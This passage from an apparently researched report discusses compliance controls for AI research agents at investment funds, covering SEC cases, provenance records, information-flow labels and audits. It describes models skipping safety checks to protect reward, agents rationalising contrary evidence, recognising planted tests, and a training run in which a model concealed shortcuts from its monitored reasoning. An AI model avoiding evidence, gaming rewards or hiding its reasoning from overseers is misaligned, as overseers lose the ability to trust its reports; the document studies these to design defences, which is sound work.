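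### Learning not to look

An agent can also avoid alerts by not checking where its information came from. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested how often four models looked for evidence of a problem before approving a system's launch, in fields that included financial fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150 and cancelling earned nothing. In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when it lost them no points and created no obligations. When looking lost them 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 looked 72 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 33 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32 percent and o3 18 percent.

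Skipping the check was sometimes the best way to score points. If there was a 10 percent chance of a problem and every problem caused a failure, launching immediately would earn 75 points on average, compared with 30 for checking first. But this arithmetic doesn't fully explain the models' choices, because raising the stated chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent in the main experiment increased checking by at most 21 percentage points.

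Tafveez found essentially no sign that the models avoided knowledge because it would oblige them to act. The threat of losing the reward mattered more, at least for o3. o3 looked only 40 percent of the time when looking was free but could lead to delay or cancellation, and 86 percent of the time when looking created a duty to fix problems but no such threat.

A fund that rewards its agent for profitable findings could create the same incentive. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for each finding it delivers and nothing for one it escalates, and 5 percent of its findings rest on restricted inputs. It would average 95 points per finding if it checked every source and escalated the restricted findings, but 100 if it never checked, so training would teach it to stop checking.

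A penalty of *P* points for delivering a restricted finding would lower the second average to 100 − 0.05*P*. The agent would then score higher by checking if *P* were more than 100. This works in a training set, where the trainers know which inputs are restricted. If the fund kept training the agent on its daily work and caught only one restricted finding in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 points. It would be simpler to have software look up each item's source automatically, so that the agent can't skip the check.

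The agent might still explain away what the look-up shows. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents that recognised a claim as false or contradictory, then persuaded themselves it was defensible. An analyst agent might similarly decide that a confidentiality heading is standard wording that nobody takes seriously. Its reward should therefore depend on whether it escalated the right items, not on how convincing its explanation is. A fund has legal reasons to worry about both habits, because in *Goffer* the jury could treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

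### When the law changes

A court ruling can make a model's training outdated overnight. If the Ninth Circuit reverses the verdict against Panuwat, lawyers may need to relabel every training example in which one company's secret affects another company's shares.

Dou and colleagues tested how well *FinGuard* could adapt to ten policy documents from sources it had not seen by training it on questions based on them. Its F1 score on those policies rose from 68 to 94. All 100 test questions were violations, so these scores mean it caught 88 instead of 52. The test could not show whether it had also begun to flag more questions that broke no policy.

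Another option is to give the model the current policy with each task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for classifying content, works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that developers can then revise the policy without retraining the model. But the company's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that reasoning from a policy can take more time and computing power.

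It would be sensible to train the agent to trace sources and read licence terms, because those skills will remain useful whatever the courts decide. The legal rules would be better supplied as text that lawyers can update.

### Training, fixed rules and asking a person

Fixed rules are better wherever a fund can state in advance what is forbidden. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) recommends giving divisions on opposite sides of an information barrier different versions of a firm's internal language model. The barrier then doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so rewarding the model for profit can't weaken it.

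Rules about who may open or send a file don't always track what happens to its contents. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of one agent that may read a confidential deal room and another that may message a trading desk. Each action is allowed, and checking them one at a time doesn't show whether information from the deal room has reached the desk. A trained model might detect that a message resembles the confidential file, but it could also flag an honest forecast as a leak.

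A fund can also add a check that requires no training. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker has a model list each transfer of information, including its sender, recipient and terms, and decide whether to allow it. On one benchmark, it reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33 to 8 percent. In more realistic tasks using three tools, it reduced another model's leak rate from 29 to 17 percent, a rate that would still be far too high for a fund to rely on the check alone.

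A compliance officer can telephone the vendor, question the employee who supplied a figure and take responsibility for the decision, which neither rules nor a model can do. But at five minutes an item, reading all 10,000 items would take 833 hours, while reading only the 219 alerts would take about 18. Fixed rules should therefore handle the clear cases first, the trained agent should sort the rest, and the officer should decide on the items the agent flags.

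The officer's decisions can become new training examples, but they cover only the items the agent flagged. The missed item is among the other 9,781, and an officer who read 500 of those at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding it. The fund would learn more by hiding fictional restricted files in copies of old research tasks and counting how many the agent escalates.

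## Virtu and the records that would let someone check an agent

Hidden test files show how an agent behaves in a test, but checking its past work requires records. The SEC's case against the trading firm Virtu shows that a firm without such records can face legal action even if nobody traded on a secret.

### A database with two shared passwords

Virtu Americas, a US brokerage, ran two businesses that it said it kept apart. One carried out share orders for large institutions, usually for a commission, and the other traded with the firm's own money. On 12 September 2023 the SEC (2023) sued the brokerage and its parent company. The SEC alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the brokerage and its affiliates, including the firm's own traders, could open a database of customers' completed orders using two sets of widely shared usernames and passwords.

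The database showed who had traded, what they had bought or sold, and at what price and volume. Information about completed orders can still be valuable, because an institution that has been buying all day may well keep buying the next day, and a trader who knows this can buy first. Virtu allegedly told customers, even those who asked specifically, that only staff who needed the information could see it.

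According to Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023), the SEC alleged that Virtu did not know which employees were opening the database and so could not test for misuse. When employees share a password, a log does not show whether a clerk or a trader opened the database. The SEC did not allege that anyone had misused the data, but Virtu had no good way to prove that its traders had not.

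Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, said it had tried to settle but could not reach acceptable terms. According to Sidley, it also said that it had itself told SEC examiners about the problem during a routine inspection, and that the data had been only "hypothetically accessible" to more employees than intended. But the SEC alleged that Virtu spotted the weakness in August 2018 and took until April 2019 to fix it, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025).

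The timeline in Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Virtu Financial Inc. et al* shows that the SEC and Virtu moved to settle in July 2025 and that a government shutdown then delayed the deal. Lawyers' and journalists' accounts of the outcome conflict. One dates the settlement to 2023, and another adds a censure. The best source is the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), which records that a court entered the final judgment on 2 December 2025. Without admitting or denying the allegations, Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company, Virtu Financial.

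The dropped claims included allegations that Virtu had misled its customers, which the judge had refused to dismiss in August 2024. At that hearing, lawyers for both sides agreed that there was no directly applicable precedent on section 15(g), according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). Because the case then settled, no court has explained in detail how good a firm's barriers must be.

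### Punishing weak controls

Section 15(g) requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies reasonably designed, given the nature of its business, to prevent the misuse of MNPI. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, codified at *§ 80b–4a*, places almost the same duty on investment advisers, including many fund managers. Congress added both sections in 1988, and neither covers a private investor who runs an agent at home.

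Under these sections the SEC can act against a firm whose policies are missing, badly designed or ignored, without proving a trade, a breach of trust or an intent to deceive. In 2024 it used section 204A against Marathon, an investment firm that buys the debt of troubled companies. Marathon often joined committees of lenders that could receive inside information, but its policies did not properly address that risk. The SEC's *Advisory Firm Marathon Asset Management Charged with Policies Failures* (2024) reports that Marathon paid $1.5 million. A month earlier another adviser, Sound Point, had agreed to pay $1.8 million over its handling of inside information when trading packages of company loans (SEC (2024)). Cozen O'Connor's *SEC Asserts Enforcement Authority for Inadequate 204A Policies and Procedures* (2024) notes that the SEC had settled such cases before without specifically finding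 that anyone had misused information.

A fund could easily repeat both mistakes with agents. If its policy covers analysts' phone calls and emails but not an agent that opens thousands of files overnight, the policy leaves out a risk of the fund's actual business, as Marathon's did. And if 20 agents share one login to the fund's document store, an auditor can't tell from the log which of them opened a confidential file, as with Virtu's shared password. Engineers often set up shared logins for software because they are convenient.

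The SEC may bring fewer of these cases under its current leadership, which prefers to pursue conventional fraud. The National Law Review takes the Virtu settlement as a sign that the SEC will still pursue policy failures in some circumstances, but the settlement is weak evidence because the SEC's previous leaders started the case.

Whether a policy is reasonable depends partly on what other firms do. Michael and colleagues point out that the industry has not yet settled on standards for AI. A fund that kept good records now would be ahead of many competitors, and its practices might help set the standard.

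### Whose knowledge counts?

Unlike a failure of controls, fraud requires a state of mind, and Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for it in the people around the model. Suppose a data engineer connects an agent to a shared drive, knowing it holds another company's secret merger plans. The agent uses the plans in a memo, and a portfolio manager who knows nothing about them buys the shares. A court may attribute to a firm what its employees learn in doing their jobs, though a firm doesn't automatically know everything they know. The engineer's knowledge could therefore count against the fund, as could a decision by the engineer not to look at what was on the drive.

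Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI and securities law*, is less confident that existing law can handle AI agents. He argues that agents, which can plan and act for long periods without human direction, conflict with a system that depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". In a later article in the series, Hall calls on Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the SEC to work out the rules case by case, as it did with cryptocurrency. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025) raises a similar doubt about criminal law, where intent usually separates innocent conduct from wrongdoing.

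The Skadden lawyers' approach probably works for most of what could go wrong at a fund, because someone chose the data, set the permissions and approved the trade. Hall's concern is most serious when an agent does something unexpected, such as breaking into a supplier's server, and nobody at the fund knows about it or has avoided finding out. In that case the fund might not have committed fraud, but the SEC could still ask why its controls allowed the break-in. Asking about controls would not help a case against a private investor, whom neither section covers.

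A trader who already has a tip could also use an AI analysis as an alibi. Axelrod and Engelmyer concede that a few Google searches could have served this purpose ten years ago, but AI makes it much easier to produce a coherent case for the trade. A dishonest trader could also ask for ten analyses and keep only the one that supports buying. A record of all ten, with the time of each request, makes that alibi much weaker. The record still wouldn't include anything the trader heard elsewhere and never typed in, so investigators would also need phone records, messages and witnesses.

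### What regulators ask for

The most specific guidance on agents comes from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or misuse sensitive data, and that their many steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, how to track its actions and decisions, and where a human should step in. It also mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used. FINRA did not present these suggestions as new rules.

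The SEC has relied mainly on its existing rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive technology. Its 2026 examination priorities include how firms supervise their use of AI. According to Alston & Bird, the priorities also stress access controls and whether a firm's stated controls match what it does, which was also the main issue in Virtu's case.

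Britain's FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan to write special rules for AI. It relies partly on the Senior Managers Regime, which requires financial firms to name the executives responsible for particular parts of their business. This partly answers Hall's question about who is responsible when an agent acts. The FCA can discipline a named executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, though the executive is not automatically guilty of insider dealing.

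None of this guidance tells a fund exactly what to record about each item that an agent reads.

### The fields of a provenance record

A provenance record should let someone who was not there work out where an item came from, whether the fund was allowed to use it and what the agent did with it. The table shows a possible entry for a licensed card-spending figure from Larkfield, a fictional data vendor.

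| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Digital fingerprint of the file, and the location of a sealed copy |
| Publisher | Larkfield |
| Route | Followed a link on Larkfield's customer site |
| Time of access | 3 March 2026, 09:14 |
| Account and purpose | Agent 12's own login, opened for investment research |
| Barriers | Password accepted; no block on automated visitors |
| Terms | Licence dated 1 January 2026; trading allowed, resale forbidden; copy kept |
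| Companies affected | One retailer and its two main suppliers |
| Date likely to become public | 28 April 2026, when the retailer reports |
| Who has seen it | Agents 12 and 15; no humans |
| Conclusions that use it | Sales forecast in memo 881 |
| Model and settings | Model version, instructions and saved search results |
| Decision | Passed by automatic rule; no escalation |

Several of these fields follow the inventory that Michael and colleagues recommend for restricted data, which lists each item's source, the limits on its use, the securities it affects, the people and systems with access, and the date it arrived. The extra fields are included because an agent may find an item by itself and pass it to other agents. The record includes a copy of the terms because a website can change them later. The list of conclusions lets the fund find every memo affected by a vendor like App Annie.

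Ordinary software should write the record as each file arrives, so that the agent can't leave anything out.

The fund also needs to show that nobody has edited the record afterwards. One method is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short code that a standard formula calculates from the text, and to include the previous entry's code in the calculation:

Code for entry 501 = fingerprint(text of entry 501 + code for entry 500)

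If someone later changes entry 300, its code changes, and so does every code after it. The fund can send the latest code to an outside auditor each evening, so it can't rebuild the chain unnoticed. This protects only what the software recorded. It can't reveal a file that bypassed the software, or a lie that a user typed into the "publisher" field.

Reading the record, like reading a restricted list, can reveal a secret. Only compliance staff should be able to read the entries for confidential files, and each staff member should have a separate login.

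### Labels that travel with the data

A record helps someone investigate afterwards, but it does not stop a restricted figure from reaching a trader. Information-flow control tries to do that by attaching a label to each item and carrying the label through every step of the work. The basic rule is that an output inherits all the restrictions on its inputs:

Restrictions on output = restrictions on input A + restrictions on input B + ...

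Suppose an agent writes a summary that combines an unrestricted newspaper report with a supplier's confidential spreadsheet marked "no trading". The summary is then marked "no trading" too, even if it contains no figures from the spreadsheet. When the agent tries to send it to the fund manager, software checks the label and blocks the message. This works whether or not the agent noticed the problem or wanted to help. The check would also catch a line such as "motor orders up 6 percent" that one agent had copied into another's notes, because the label would have been copied with the line.

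The drawback is that restrictions spread quickly. A language model can draw on anything it has read when it writes a sentence, so the safe assumption is that every input affects the whole output. If 0.2 percent of items are restricted and a memo draws on 200 of them, chosen independently, the chance that at least one is restricted is:

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent

A third of the memos would be blocked. A report that drew on ten memos would have about a 98 percent chance of being restricted, and the fund would soon have little left to use.

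Recent systems reduce this problem by keeping doubtful items away from the main model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside documents. A separate model, which cannot use tools, reads the documents and fills in values, and software tracks where each value came from. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. It used a little under three times as much text as that agent, a rough measure of running cost.

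*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that also hides restricted values from the main model. The model can pass a hidden value to a tool without reading it, or send a separate model a narrow question about it. A fund could use this design to check whether a file carries a confidentiality notice and receive only "yes" or "no".

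Both systems were built mainly to stop attackers from hijacking an agent with instructions hidden in a document. Their tasks were also simpler than investment research, which often requires an agent to change its plan after reading something, so the loss of 7 percentage points on AgentDojo could be larger at a fund. If a vendor falsely promises that its data is clean, the software will carry the wrong label from start to finish.

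### Auditing a year of reports

Suppose a fund's agents wrote 20,000 reports last year and an outside auditor wants to know how many relied on restricted inputs. The auditor should start by checking the provenance record against the fund's other systems. If the document store shows that agents opened 61,400 files but the provenance record lists only 61,150, the auditor should find the missing 250 before testing anything else.

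The next job is to draw 300 reports at random and trace each important figure back to its source. If the auditor finds no violations, the true rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. If a fraction *p* of all reports contain a violation, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

An auditor who checks about 300 reports and finds no violations can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of all reports contain one. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of reports checked. For 20,000 reports, it still allows for almost 200 reports with violations. Reducing the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean reports.

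The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor notices only 60 percent of them, the limit after 300 clean reports is about 1.7 percent. The calculation also treats all reports alike, although one violation before a takeover could matter more than fifty trivial ones. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample from reports that came just before large trades or important company news, and keep its results separate from the random sample's.

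When a report turns out to rest on a doubtful source, the auditor can rerun the analysis without it. One rerun proves little, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the agent's sales forecasts for one company typically vary by $10 million from run to run. With 20 runs that include the source and 20 that don't, chance alone would typically produce a difference of:

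$10 million × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ $3.2 million

The auditor could then detect an effect larger than about $6 million, but would need about 200 runs of each kind to detect a $2 million effect.

The reruns must also start from the moment before the agent found the source, using the same model version and saved search results. AI companies retire old models, so a fund that rents one may be unable to rerun last year's work. A fund can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of an open-weight model. Even a perfect rerun would not settle whether a trade broke the SEC's awareness rule.

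The auditor can measure how often the agents miss restricted files by planting fictional ones in a copy of the fund's system. The copy must have no connection to trading, or an invented figure could lead to a real trade. Suppose the auditor plants 60 files, some on a shared drive, some in emails and some in another agent's notes, and the agents escalate 57. They caught 95 percent, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 99 percent.

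Planted documents reveal only the failures that the auditor thought of. An agent may also recognise the test, particularly if the documents all look alike. The auditor can make this less likely by varying the documents' style and hiding them among thousands of ordinary files. The staff who build the agent should not see the planted documents beforehand, because they might train the agent on them.

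### Knowledge inside the model

All these methods track files, but a model can also learn from confidential data during training. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* connects this problem to Virtu because firms often train trading models on records of customers' orders, the kind of data to which Virtu allegedly failed to restrict access. The law firm asks whether a fund trades on inside information when it relies on such a model but no human has read the records. The SEC has not yet brought a case on this theory.

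Suppose a brokerage trains a model on its customers' orders, and the model learns that institutions which buy heavily on Monday usually buy again on Tuesday. A trader then asks it for a forecast. The provenance record shows no restricted file, because the agent opened none that day, and the labels on the forecast don't mark anything as restricted. Planted documents would test only what the agent does with new files. Rerunning the analysis would not help, since the same knowledge would affect every run. As Gesmer Updegrove points out, models don't record which pieces of training data influenced an answer.

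The fund can extend its records to cover training. For every model it trains itself, it should list the data sets with their terms and dates, and apply the strictest of those terms to the model. An auditor can then train a second model without the doubtful data and compare the two models' forecasts. This is expensive for a large model but may be practical for a small one.

Funds rarely know what data was used to train a model they rent from an AI company. They can ask for a contractual promise about confidential data, but such promises can be broken, as App Annie's were. The risk from confidential figures should fade as they go out of date, but a lasting pattern, such as how one large investor usually splits its orders, could remain useful for years.

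### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might search it for mentions of a restricted source. If an agent writes "the leaked figure suggests higher sales", the auditor should investigate. It is much less safe to conclude from a lack of such mentions that the agent used no restricted source, because a model can use information without mentioning it.

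Google reported a clear example in October 2026, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking improper shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

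Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it concealed or left out would have risen from 112 to about 459. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have reported an improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment was small, Google did not use it for any released model, and it did not involve inside information, so the percentages may not carry over to an analyst agent. But a fund could easily create the same pressure by penalising its agent whenever the reasoning mentioned a restricted file. The agent might then learn to stop mentioning such files while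 still using them.

Some models may also be able to control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this unusually well, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. A fund should therefore keep its agents' reasoning for auditors to search, but never reward or punish an agent for what that reasoning contains. If the reasoning doesn't mention a file, the auditor still has to check the access log to see whether the agent opened it.
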